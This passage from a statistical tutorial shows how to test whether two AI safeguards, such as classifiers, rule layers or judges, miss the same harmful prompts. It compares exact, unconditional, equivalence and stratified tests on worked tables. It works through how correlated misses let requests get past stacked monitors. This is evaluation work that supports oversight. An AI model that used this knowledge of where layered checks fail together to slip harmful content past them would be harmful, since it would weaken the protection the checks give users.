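| Pearson | 2 or more | 7.2% | 67% | 5.2% |
| Yates | 3 or more | 0.5% | 26% | 1.2% |
| Fisher | 3 or more | 0.5% | 26% | 1.8% |
| Fisher mid-p | 2 or more | 7.2% | 67% | 3.4% |

Averaged this way, the false positive rate of Pearson's test is close to the nominal 5%, and the mid-p version's rate is below 5%. Fisher's test is still far too strict. When both totals are five, the mid-p version has the same 7.2% false positive rate as Pearson's test, so an evaluator who gets those totals cannot rely on its average.

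### Should the totals count as fixed?

Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about whether an exact test of association should treat the table's row and column totals as fixed. A paired evaluation fixes only the number of items, n, and the number that each system fails is known only after the evaluation is run.

Fisher's famous tea-tasting experiment is one of the few that fix both the row and column totals in advance. A woman claimed that she could tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. In Fisher's design, she tastes eight cups, knowing that four are of each kind, so the number of cups of each kind and the number she assigns to each kind are both four. Someone who is guessing gets all eight right with probability 1/70.

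In 1945 George Barnard objected that Fisher's method discards evidence when the totals are free to vary. For example, if everyone in one group of three succeeds and everyone in another group of three fails, Fisher's method gives this outcome a probability of 1/20. If the totals can vary, the probability is at most 1/64.

Yates defends Fisher's exact test with a card game. Five cards are dealt from each of two packs, and a player bets that the first hand has at least three more red cards than the second. If every card is equally likely to be red or black, the chance of winning is 5.5%. Knowing how many of the ten cards are red changes this chance to 10.3% if five are red, 2.4% if six are, and zero if two or fewer are. A player who uses this information will win money from one who always assumes 5.5%. Yates argues that the totals of a table work in the same way. They indicate how sensitive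 the data are, but almost nothing about whether an association exists, so p-values should be calculated with the totals taken into account.

Barnard accepted this view and withdrew his test in 1949. In the discussion of Yates's paper, he calculated that, for the two groups of three, the table's contents carry almost 14 times as much information as its totals about whether the odds ratio is about 7.4 or 1. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* cites a higher estimate of the information lost, up to 26%.

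I think the card game is a good reason to look at the totals before trusting a p-value. When each system has five misses, Pearson's test gives a false positive 7.2% of the time, and its lower error rate with other totals doesn't help an evaluator who has these. But Fisher's test still has the practical problem that fixing both totals leaves very few possible results. In the example, the evaluator can choose a false positive rate of 0.5% or 7.2%, but nothing in between.

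In 1950, K. D. Tocher proposed using a random number to decide borderline results, a procedure described in *Nearest Neighbor Methods for Testing Reflexivity and Species-Correspondence* (2014). Here the test would always reject at three or more joint misses, and at exactly two it would reject with probability 0.675. The false positive rate is then exactly 5%, and the power is 54%, about twice that of Fisher's test, so most of the lost power comes from the gaps between possible results. Hardly anyone uses Tocher's method because two evaluators with identical data could reach opposite conclusions.

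### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

Unconditional tests let at least one of the totals vary. This allows more possible tables and makes the gaps between p-values smaller, but the unknown failure rates no longer cancel. The analyst therefore ranks all possible tables from least to most extreme, calculates the probability of a table at least as extreme as the observed one for every possible failure rate, and reports the highest of these probabilities as the p-value. Because this covers the worst case, the false positive rate cannot exceed 5%.

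The tests differ in how they rank the tables. Barnard's original version built up the ranking table by table, and later versions use a measure such as Pearson's statistic. R. D. Boschloo's 1970 test ranks the tables by Fisher's p-value. Boschloo's p-value is never larger than Fisher's, so his test rejects whenever Fisher's does and sometimes when Fisher's does not.

We treat the first safeguard's five misses among the 50 items as fixed. If the misses are independent, the second safeguard has the same miss rate on those five items as on the other 45. If that rate is 10%, Fisher's p-value would be 0.072 or lower in only 3.2% of evaluations. This percentage peaks at 5.1% when the miss rate is 50%, so Boschloo's p-value is 0.051.

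But a safeguard that missed 5 items out of 50 almost certainly does not miss half of them in general. A refinement by Berger and Boos searches only the failure rates inside a very wide confidence interval, then adds to the p-value the small chance that the interval excludes the true rate. A 99.99% interval for the second safeguard's failure rate ends at about 35%, and the p-value falls to 0.038. The refinement matters even more in an example from Lydersen (2018), *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables*, where it lowers an unconditional p-value from 0.082 to 0.0499.

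Holding one system's total fixed in this way is valid in a paired evaluation, because if the false positive rate is at most 5% for every total that system could have, it is at most 5% overall. This is useful because much of the available software assumes two groups of known size. The R package exact2x2, which Michael Fay maintains, offers Fisher's test as well as Boschloo's and other unconditional tests.

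Shan and Wilding (2014), in *Unconditional Tests for Association in 2 by 2 Contingency Tables*, compared ways of handling the unknown rates when only the total number of observations is fixed. They found that a method combining estimation with a worst-case search had a false positive rate much closer to the nominal level than the others. It was also generally more powerful in the scenarios they considered.

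### Published comparisons

Most published comparisons of these tests use two separate groups of fixed size, such as patients on two treatments. Their specific figures don't apply to paired evaluations, but the gaps between possible results have the same effect.

In 1978, Joseph Berkson calculated false positive rates for one-sided tests at the 5% level, some of which Yates reproduces. The figures below are for a success rate of 20% in both groups.

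| Size of each group | Pearson | Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 3.5% |

Berkson concluded that nobody should use Fisher's test to compare groups of equal size. Yates replied that Berkson's calculation is irrelevant in practice because it averages over totals that the analyst knows did not occur. Both are right about the numbers, but they disagree about whether a false positive rate should describe all the evaluations one might have run or only those with the same totals as the one actually run.

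Lydersen, Laake and Fagerland (2007), in *Bedre hypotesetester i 2x2 tabeller* ("Better hypothesis tests in 2×2 tables"), compared the sample sizes that three tests need to detect a difference between rates of 3% and 20% with 80% power. Fisher's test needs 60 people per group, while its mid-p version and Boschloo's test need 52.

They also analyse a table with the same design as a paired evaluation, in which researchers classified 88 people by whether they had a genetic variant and whether they had a certain eye condition. None of the 16 people with the variant had the condition, compared with 15 of the other 72. Fisher's p-value is 0.063, the unconditional p-value is 0.051 and the mid-p value is 0.045. Two years later, in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, the same three statisticians wrote that the traditional Fisher's test "should practically never be used".

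Other comparisons mostly agree. *Tests for 2 x 2 Tables in Clinical Trials* (Hasselblad and Lokhnygina, 2007) found that Yates's correction was always inferior to Fisher's test, and that Fisher's test was so conservative that analysts should look for alternatives. For certain sample sizes, Barnard's test and the mid-p version of Fisher's test stayed within the nominal significance level and had more power. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) reviews an extensive comparison in which Barnard's original test was the most powerful on average, and the mid-p value was the best approximation to it.

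The mid-p value, which H. O. Lancaster suggested in 1961, is popular because it requires no search over failure rates. According to *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (2011), its distribution under the null hypothesis is closer to uniform than that of the ordinary p-value, though the type I error rate of a test based on it may exceed the nominal level. The difference between the two distributions is large when failures are few. In the 50-item example, Fisher's p-value equals 1 in 58% of evaluations when the misses are independent.

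*An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) uses optimisation to choose which tables lead to rejection. For trials of up to 300 people, the test it recommends has power comparable to the mid-p version and guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5%, though computing it can take up to about two hours.

For most paired evaluations with few joint failures, the mid-p value is probably the best default. If it is especially important to avoid a false claim of dependence, Boschloo's test is better than Fisher's, since it also keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen significance level but loses less power.

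### Must expected counts be at least five?

Many guides recommend Pearson's test when all the expected counts are at least five and Fisher's test otherwise. Yates traces this threshold to a rule of thumb that Fisher published in 1925. William Cochran later relaxed the rule for larger tables, allowing up to 20% of cells to have expected counts below five. One cell is 25% of a two-by-two table, so all four expected counts must still be at least five. Researchers still use the rule. For example, *DRILS* (2026), which uses language models to predict the effects of changes to software requirements, cites the 20% version when introducing Fisher's test. It then uses the test to compare the precision and recall of two approaches.

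The chi-square test's usual rule is that every expected count should be at least 5. In paired evaluations, the smallest expected count is usually that of the joint failures, np₁p₂, where n is the number of items and p₁ and p₂ are the two systems' failure rates. Meeting the rule therefore takes 500 items if each system fails on 10% of them, 2,000 if each fails on 5%, and 50,000 if each fails on 1%.

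Meeting the rule doesn't guarantee an accurate result either. The table below gives exact false positive rates at the 5% level, with both totals fixed.

| Items | Failures by each system | Expected joint failures | Pearson | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 and 3 | 0.18 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 4 and 4 | 0.32 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 50 | 5 and 4 | 0.40 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 7.2% | 0.5% |
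| 50 | 6 and 5 | 0.60 | 10.3% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 6 and 6 | 0.72 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 500 | 50 and 50 | 5.0 | 7.6% | 4.6% |
| 500 | 51 and 50 | 5.1 | 4.6% | 4.6% |

With 500 items and 50 failures per system, the expected count satisfies the rule, but Pearson's test has a higher false positive rate than in the 50-item example, where the expected count is a tenth as large. If one system fails one more of the 500 items, the rate falls to 4.6%. When the expected count is below the threshold, the rate can be well under 5% or far above it. The worst case in the table is three failures per system, where a single joint failure gives a Pearson p-value of 0.040, although chance alone would produce at least one joint failure 17% of the time.

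Pearson's test is unreliable when expected counts are very small, but there is nothing special about a threshold of five. Ian Campbell has proposed lowering it to one and multiplying Pearson's statistic by (n − 1)/n. Busing, Weaver and Dubois (2016), in *2 × 2 Tables*, consider this version theoretically sounder and its p-values more accurate. Yates called the adjustment trivial, and in the 50-item example it only changes the p-value from 0.018 to 0.020. The expected count there is 0.5, so an evaluator following Campbell's rule would use Fisher's test anyway. A computer can calculate the exact probabilities for any of these tables almost instantly, so doing that seems better than relying on a threshold.

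### One-sided and two-sided tests

A one-sided test checks only for more joint failures than independence predicts, while a two-sided test also checks for fewer. A one-sided test usually suits an evaluator deciding whether to trust the product of two miss rates, because the main concern is too many joint misses. A two-sided test is appropriate if unusually little overlap would also matter, for example as evidence that two safeguards complement each other.

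The null hypothesis alone does not determine which test to use. *R. A. Fisher's Exact Test Revisited* (2024) shows this with Fisher's tea experiment. If the woman is guessing, she is as likely to get all eight cups wrong as all eight right, so a test that rejects only when every answer is wrong has the same false positive rate as Fisher's. We would prefer Fisher's test only if we already thought she might be able to tell whether the milk or the tea was poured first.

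When failures are few, the tests often cannot detect fewer joint failures than independence predicts. In the 50-item example, independent safeguards have no joint misses 58% of the time, so finding none could not be significant. All rejections in that example therefore come from the upper tail, and Fisher's p-value is 0.072 whether the test is one-sided or two-sided.

A two-sided p-value can also be defined as twice the one-sided p-value. This gives 0.144 for Fisher's test and 0.077 for the mid-p version, so the mid-p result is no longer significant. Yates prefers doubling and reports that Fisher did too. When David Finney asked about lopsided tables in 1946, Fisher replied that doubling the probability is equivalent to halving the threshold, so that the threshold in each direction is one in forty.

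Yates objects to adding up the two tails because tiny changes in the data can move the p-value a lot. He compares two tables, each with 40 observations and seven successes, six of them in the first group. If both groups have 20 members, doubling the one-sided p-value and adding the tails both give 0.092. If the groups have 19 and 21 members, doubling gives 0.067, but adding the outcomes in the other tail that are at least as far from expectation gives 0.040. Most statistical software nevertheless adds up the probabilities of all tables no more likely than the observed one, as in the calculation of 0.072 above.

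The convention used to compute the p-value can determine whether a result is significant. For one table in Lydersen's lecture, Fisher's p-value is 0.041 one-sided, 0.057 two-sided by adding and 0.082 two-sided by doubling, and the doubled mid-p value is 0.046. An evaluator who picks among these after seeing the data can make a borderline overlap look significant or not, so the evaluator has to choose the test, direction and convention before counting joint failures.

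## Why a non-significant result does not establish independence

Suppose an evaluator runs two safeguards on 500 harmful prompts. Each misses ten, and no prompt gets past both. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1, but this doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently. Each miss rate is 2%, so independence predicts a joint miss rate of 0.04%, or 0.2 joint misses in 500 prompts. Finding none would be unsurprising whether the safeguards were independent or moderately dependent.

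Finding no joint misses in 500 prompts leaves open a joint miss rate as high as about 0.6%, fifteen times the rate that independence predicts. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound, u, the highest rate at which 500 prompts would still produce no joint miss 5% of the time. Solving (1 − u)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives u = 1 − 0.05^(1/500). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this formula for medical trials in which no patient has an adverse event.

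Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, points out that a p-value can be evidence against a null hypothesis but never for it. This problem is worst when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider separately written programs that each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in an hour. If they fail independently, the probability that two fail together is around 10⁻¹⁰ an hour. Even if the true probability were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a hundred years of testing would probably show no coincident failure.

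### How often the test would detect dependence

If two independent safeguards each have ten misses, they have at least one joint miss 18% of the time and at least two 1.5% of the time. Fisher's test therefore rejects independence at the 5% level only when there are at least two joint misses. The same is true of the mid-p version, because its p-value for one joint miss is 0.10.

If the true joint miss rate is 0.2%, five times the prediction, the expected number of joint misses is 1. Counts of rare events approximately follow the Poisson distribution, which gives a 37% chance of no joint miss, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. An exact calculation with both totals fixed at ten also gives 26% for two or more, so the evaluator would overlook this dependence in about three evaluations out of four. For 80% power, the expected number of joint misses would have to be about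 3, fifteen times the prediction.

### How many items an evaluation needs

The same approximation provides a way to plan the number of items. The evaluator first chooses a ratio r between the true joint failure rate and p₁p₂ that the test should detect. Let m = np₁p₂ be the number of joint failures expected under independence. The remaining steps are:

1. For a trial value of m, find the smallest count k that a Poisson variable with mean m reaches at most 5% of the time.
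2. Calculate how often a Poisson variable with mean rm reaches k. This is the power.
3. Find the smallest m beyond which the power never falls below 80%, then divide it by p₁p₂ to get n.

The power drops each time k rises by one, so the first m that reaches 80% may not be enough. Only r and m enter the search, so one search works for all failure rates. The required m is about 10.2 to detect a doubling of the joint failure rate, 3.4 to detect a tripling and 1.1 to detect a fivefold increase. In the last case, independence produces four or more joint failures 2.6% of the time, and a fivefold increase produces them 80% of the time. Dividing by p₁p₂ gives these approximate numbers of items:

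| Failure rate of each system | To detect twice the predicted joint rate | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 340 | 110 |
| 5% | 4,100 | 1,400 | 440 |
| 2% | 25,400 | 8,500 | 2,800 |
| 1% | 102,000 | 34,100 | 11,000 |

Halving both failure rates quadruples the number of items needed to detect the same degree of dependence, so dependence becomes harder to measure as the systems improve. A test of the safeguards in the example would need 2,800 prompts, not 500, to have a good chance of detecting a fivefold excess of joint failures.

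The table's item counts are conservative when failures are common. Fisher's test has 87% power against a fivefold excess with 441 items and 22 failures by each system, and 94% power with 110 items and 11 failures by each. If each item is expensive, an evaluator can repeat the exact calculation for smaller numbers of items.

### Intervals for the joint failure rate

A confidence interval is more informative than "not significant" because it gives the range of dependence that the data have not ruled out. The usual exact interval for the joint failure rate is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its lower limit is the rate at which a or more joint failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which a or fewer would. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* expresses such limits as quantiles of the beta distribution, which most statistical software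 can calculate. In the notation used here, the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(a, n − a + 1), or zero if a is zero, and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(a + 1, n − a).

Yang's rule layer and judge jointly missed 7 of 560 actions, which gives an interval of 0.5% to 2.6% for the joint miss rate. The rate predicted under independence is 1.4%, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the prediction to nearly twice it. The two judges jointly missed 29 actions, which gives an interval of 3.5% to just over 7%. Even the lower end is three times the rate predicted under independence for that pair.

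Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Agresti and Min (2001) show in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* that part of the excess comes from inverting two separate one-sided tests, and that inverting a single two-sided test is less conservative. A mid-p interval is also narrower. In the 500-prompt example, it lowers the one-sided bound from 0.60% to 0.46%, which is still more than eleven times the prediction.

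These intervals treat the prediction p₁p₂ as known, although the evaluator estimates it from the same items. An interval for the odds ratio avoids this problem.

### Intervals for the odds ratio and φ

The standard interval for the odds ratio uses its logarithm, since the logarithm's distribution is closer to normal. CBU statistics Wiki's *Testing an odds ratio* gives the approximate variance:

1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d.

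For the rule layer and the judge, the odds ratio is 0.86 and the standard error of its logarithm is 0.42. Adding and subtracting 1.645 standard errors on the log scale and converting back gives a 90% interval from 0.43 to 1.72. Yang's exact interval is slightly wider, from 0.37 to 1.79. The seven joint misses account for four-fifths of the logarithm's variance, so adding hundreds of items that neither gate misses would hardly narrow the interval.

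If any cell is zero, the formula divides by zero. *A New Confidence Interval for Odds Ratio* (2019) points out that the interval then does not exist. The common remedy is to add one half to every cell. In the 500-prompt example, this produces an odds ratio of 2.2, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 40. The estimate suggests positive dependence even though the safeguards never failed together. Agresti (1999) explains that adding the same amount to each cell pulls the counts towards a table with four equal cells. He obtained better coverage by pulling them towards independence instead, and by extending the interval in the appropriate direction when a cell is zero.

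We can calculate an exact interval without adding halves to the counts. As in the earlier power calculation for Fisher's test, we multiply the probability of each possible table by θ^a, where θ is the odds ratio, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The upper limit is the value of θ at which the observed number of joint failures, or fewer, would occur 2.5% of the time. For the 500 prompts, the interval runs from 0 to 25, and the mid-p version runs from 0 to 19. *CooccurrenceAffinity* describes an R package that calculates both kinds of interval for how strongly two events co-occur, given how many times each occurs.

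Different methods give upper limits of 19, 25 and 40 from the same data. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* found the same sensitivity to method in small samples, but still advises researchers to report an interval when they observe no events, because leaving it out understates the evidence.

Dropping tables that contain a zero is not a safe alternative. *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test* (Liu, 2026) excludes them when measuring how far the test's mean odds ratio estimate is from the true value. In 50,000 samples of 100 people from a population with an odds ratio of 9.33, the mean estimate was 11.15. Zeros were very rare in those samples because both outcomes were common. In the 500-prompt example, however, two independent safeguards with ten misses each have no joint miss 82% of the time. The smallest odds ratio in the remaining tables is 1 × 481/(9 ×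 9), or 5.9, so excluding zeros would make every remaining pair look dependent.

For φ, an evaluator can convert the ends of the odds ratio interval. If J is the joint failure rate,

odds ratio = J(1 − p₁ − p₂ + J) / ((p₁ − J)(p₂ − J)).

With both miss rates held at 2%, an odds ratio of 25 corresponds to J = 0.55% and φ = 0.26, so the interval for φ is −0.02 to 0.26.

Two more familiar methods fail here. The usual interval for a correlation relies on a normal approximation and runs from −0.11 to 0.07. Its lower end is impossible at these miss rates, and its upper end is far too low. Bootstrapping, which resamples items from the data with replacement, fails because no resample can contain a joint miss if the original data have none. Even for two of Yang's stacks that had two joint misses each, 13.7% of the resamples contained none.

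### Equivalence tests

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the dependence is at least as large as a limit set in advance, so rejecting it supports near-independence. A large enough evaluation can show that the odds ratio lies between, say, 1/2 and 2, although no finite evaluation can show exact independence, which is an odds ratio of 1.

The standard procedure is two one-sided tests, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out for psychologists. Let L be the largest acceptable odds ratio and SE the standard error of the log odds ratio. At the 5% level, the evaluator concludes that the odds ratio lies between 1/L and L if both of these hold:

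(ln L − ln odds ratio) / SE ≥ 1.645 and (ln L + ln odds ratio) / SE ≥ 1.645.

The first test rules out too much overlap, and the second rules out too little. As *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* explains for relative risks, running both tests is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the limits. If only excess joint failures matter, the first test is enough. When there are few joint failures, the exact interval is a better basis for the tests than the standard error.

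### Choosing the limit

*Replication of null results* calls the choice of limit the main challenge in equivalence testing. For safeguards, the limit can come from the joint miss rate a user can tolerate. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful items, so independence predicts a joint miss rate of 1%, and the user can tolerate up to 2%. Putting J = 0.02 into the formula above gives L = 0.02 × 0.82/0.08², or 2.56.

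The next table applies this limit to two invented evaluations, in both of which the observed joint misses exactly match the prediction.

| | 200 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss (a) | 2 | 20 |
| Only the first misses (b) | 18 | 180 |
| Only the second misses (c) | 18 | 180 |
| Neither misses (d) | 162 | 1,620 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 1 |
| 90% interval | 0.27 to 3.64 | 0.66 to 1.50 |
| Joint miss rate at the upper end | 2.5% | 1.4% |

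A test of association is not significant in either evaluation, but only the larger evaluation supports the claim the user needs, because its whole interval lies between 1/2.56 and 2.56.

If the failures really are independent, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing both tests is approximately

n = 8.6 / (p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) · (ln L)²).

The evaluation needs about 1,200 items for the safeguards above. For two safeguards that each miss 2%, with a tolerable joint miss rate of 0.1%, L is 2.66 and the evaluation needs about 23,000 items. Testing only for excess overlap replaces 8.6 with 6.2 and reduces the second figure to about 17,000.

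A fixed limit on φ is a poor substitute because the same φ means a larger relative excess when failures are rarer. If both miss rates are 2%, φ = 0.3 means almost 16 times the predicted joint misses. Limits on absolute differences have a similar weakness, since a joint miss rate of 0.2% is five times a prediction of 0.04% but only 0.16 percentage points above it.

Ostrovski (2026), in *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables*, developed tests based on both absolute and relative deviations from independence. The smallest deviation the tests could reliably rule out was inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it took four times as many observations. Ostrovski also found that the tests declared approximate independence too often when the product of two marginal probabilities was close to zero. In 2×4 tables with 600 observations,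 the smallest tables simulated, one version's false positive rate reached 12% against a nominal 5%. Rare failures make this product small, which is another reason to use exact intervals.

### Checking the test on a dependent pair

An evaluator can check a limit by running the same equivalence test on a pair already known to be dependent. If that pair passes, the limit is too loose for a pass to be evidence of independence. Yang discarded a limit of 0.30 on φ because two judges with an odds ratio of 8.5 passed it. Those judges missed 8 and 95 of the 560 actions. At such unequal rates φ cannot exceed 0.27, so they would have met the limit even if the second judge had missed every action the first one missed.

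The dependent pair should have failure rates similar to those of the pair under study, because the rates determine both the ceiling on φ and the width of the interval. The dependent pair can also fail the test merely because the evaluation is too small, and its failure then provides little evidence about the limit. To check whether the evaluation is large enough, the evaluator can shuffle one system's outcomes many times, which makes the failures independent, and record how often the shuffled pairs pass. If they rarely do, the evaluation needs more items.

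### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, so it can provide evidence for independence as well as against it. Because dependence can vary in strength, the analyst must supply a prior, a distribution of how plausible each strength is before seeing the data, and average the probability of the data over it.

In the 500-prompt example, with ten misses each, the probability of no joint miss is 82% under independence. Observing no joint miss gives a Bayes factor in favour of independence of only 1.2 to 1 if dependence means twice the joint miss rate predicted under independence, 2.5 to 1 if it means five times that rate, and 9.8 to 1 if it means ten times. A prior that gives substantial weight to very strong dependence can therefore make the absence of joint misses look like good evidence for independence, although the data barely distinguish independence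 from a doubling. An evaluator who reports a Bayes factor should state the prior in terms of joint failure rates and show the result under several other reasonable priors.

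## Shared difficulty and tests that adjust for it

When a test of association rejects independence, the two systems may share a defect, such as the same gap in their training data. Their failures can also coincide because some items are harder than others for almost any system. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they had separate teams write the same program and hoped the versions would fail on different inputs.

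### Items of unequal difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate development does not make failures independent. They consider the population of programs that programmers might write for a task, and define an input's difficulty, θ, as the share of those programs that fail on it. Two programs drawn separately from this population both fail on a given input with probability θ². Averaging over inputs gives

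joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would equal the first term alone. The variance is positive unless practically all inputs are equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence.

The same algebra applies to two AI systems that have the same chance of failing each item. Suppose each system fails half the items with probability 2% and the other half with probability 38%, and that the two fail independently on every item. Each has an overall failure rate of 20%, so the product of their rates is 4%. Their joint failure rate is the average of 0.02² and 0.38², which is 7.2%. The difference of 3.2 percentage points is the variance of the failure probability across items, 0.18². Dividing this variance by 0.2 × 0.8 gives φ = 0.20,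 and the chi-square statistic for 1,000 items in these proportions is about 41.

The test rightly rejects independence, because both systems will fail on about 7.2% of further items from the same mixture. When the first system fails, the item is 95% likely to be a hard one, and this alone raises the second system's chance of failing from 20% to 36%. The rejection is therefore not enough to infer that the systems share a defect.

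Dependence also changes with the mix of easy and hard items, even if the systems stay the same. If only a tenth of the items were hard, each system would fail 5.6% of all items and both would fail 1.5%, almost five times the product of their failure rates. If all the items were hard, each would fail 38% and both would fail 14.4%, which equals the product. A value of φ from one benchmark may therefore be of little use for predicting φ on another.

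The problem persists even when failure rates are low. In one invented population that Eckhardt and Lee analyse, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail, and the average failure rate is about 0.02%. Applying their formula to a pair of programs gives a φ of only 0.03, but a joint failure rate about 145 times the product of their individual failure rates. They calculate that a system that takes a majority vote would need 17 such programs to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

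Eckhardt and Lee's result describes an average over many pairs of programs, but an evaluator usually has two particular systems. Two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs by luck, which Eckhardt and Lee compare to getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin. If both systems are deterministic, each always fails or always passes a given item. Their individual failure probabilities on that item are then 0 or 1, and the probability that both fail always equals the product, so independence on a single item is trivially true. For a fixed pair, conditional independence is a meaningful hypothesis only about groups of items.

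### Systems that find different items hard

Two systems built in different ways may find different items hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two systems' probabilities of failing an item, then

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose the first system fails 2% of one half of the items and 38% of the other, while the second system has the opposite pattern. Each system fails 20% of all items, but their joint failure rate is 0.02 × 0.38, or 0.76%, and φ is −0.20. If the second system instead fails 20% of the items in each half, the covariance is zero and the joint failure rate is 4%. Failures are therefore independent if difficulty is constant for one system, however much it varies for the other.

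In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini doubted that anyone could then justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They reported that Littlewood and Miller had found a positive correlation in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs. Littlewood and Miller had found a negative correlation only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors.

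Two systems can still make a poor pair when their failures are negatively dependent. Suppose one system fails on 2% of the easy half of the items and 38% of the hard half, the other fails on 70% and 50%, and their failures are independent within each half. Their covariance is negative, but they fail together on 10.2% of items, compared with 7.2% for two systems like the first.

An evaluator may know how one system's failure rate varies between groups of items but have only an overall rate for the other. In *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) show how to find the worst case for a nuclear reactor's protection system by assigning as many of the second system's failures as possible to the group where the first fails most often, then to the next group, and so on. In the example with failure rates of 2% and 38%,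 a second system with an overall rate of 20% could have all its failures in the hard half, which would make the joint failure rate 0.2 × 0.38, or 7.6%. This limit assumes that the two systems fail independently within each group.

### Testing within groups of similar items

An evaluator can check whether difficulty explains an overlap by dividing the items into groups of similar difficulty, called strata, and comparing the two systems within each group. The standard stratified test is the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test. Mantel and Haenszel developed their version for medical research, where a third factor can create a misleading association between an exposure and a disease (*Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease*, 1959).

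Suppose group k has nₖ items, of which the first system fails rₖ, the second fails sₖ and both fail aₖ. The test has four steps:

1. Calculate the joint failures expected in each group under independence, Eₖ = rₖsₖ/nₖ.
2. Calculate the variance of the joint failures in each group with its totals held fixed, Vₖ = rₖ(nₖ − rₖ)sₖ(nₖ − sₖ) / (nₖ²(nₖ − 1)).
3. Add up the differences aₖ − Eₖ over all groups, and separately add up the variances.
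4. Square the total difference, divide it by the total variance and compare the result with the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

The next table applies this to the 1,000 items of the first example, with the expected counts rounded to whole items.

| | Easy half | Hard half | All items pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Failures by each system | 10 | 190 | 200 |
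| Joint failures | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Joint failures expected | 0.2 | 72.2 | 40 |
| Variance | 0.19 | 27.8 | 25.6 |

Pearson's test on the pooled table gives a statistic of 40. In the stratified test, the differences add up to −0.4 and the variances to 28.0, so the statistic is 0.006. The difference in difficulty explains all of the pooled association.

This calculation gives McNemar's test when each table covers a single item. Here each table compares the two systems' outcomes across many items, so the calculation tests whether their failures coincide. Narrower groups contain items that are more alike, but a group adds no information if either system fails all of its items or none of them, because the variance is then zero.

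When groups have few failures, the evaluator can extend Fisher's exact test by repeatedly shuffling the second system's outcomes within each group and comparing the observed total of joint failures with the totals from the shuffles.

Two systems can share a defect even when the combined test is not significant. Suppose they jointly fail five of the easy items, with all the totals unchanged. Only 0.2 joint failures are expected among the easy items, and Fisher's test on those items alone gives a p-value of about one in four million. But the stratified statistic is only 0.76 (p = 0.38), because the excess of about five joint failures is small compared with the random variation among the hard items. Evaluators therefore have good reason to publish the counts for each group alongside the combined test.

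### When pooling hides dependence

Pooling can also make dependent failures look independent. Suppose two safeguards each see 800 harmful requests written in prose and 800 written as computer code. The first misses more of the prose and the second misses more of the code:

| | Prose | Code | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss (a) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Only the first misses (b) | 270 | 30 | 300 |
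| Only the second misses (c) | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Neither misses (d) | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Miss rates | 40% and 10% | 10% and 40% | 25% and 25% |
| Joint misses expected | 32 | 32 | 100 |
| Odds ratio | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1 |

The pooled table shows exactly the number of joint misses that independence predicts, so φ and Pearson's statistic are both zero. But within each group, the safeguards miss 18 more requests together than independence predicts. The stratified test adds the two excesses to get 36 and divides 36² by a total variance of 34.6, which gives 37.5 and a p-value of about one in a billion.

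Littlewood and colleagues give a formula that explains the cancellation:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + covariance between groups + average covariance within groups.

The covariance between groups comes from multiplying the two safeguards' deviations from their overall miss rates in each group. The product is 0.15 × −0.15, or −0.0225, in both groups. The covariance within groups is 18/800, or +0.0225. In the first example, by contrast, the covariance was positive between groups and practically zero within them.

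Someone who expects the same half-and-half mixture can still use the pooled joint miss rate of 6.25%. But for a service that receives only prose, multiplying the safeguards' miss rates on prose predicts that 4% of harmful requests will get past both, while the data show 6.25%. The pooled test does not detect this error.

### Checking whether the groups agree

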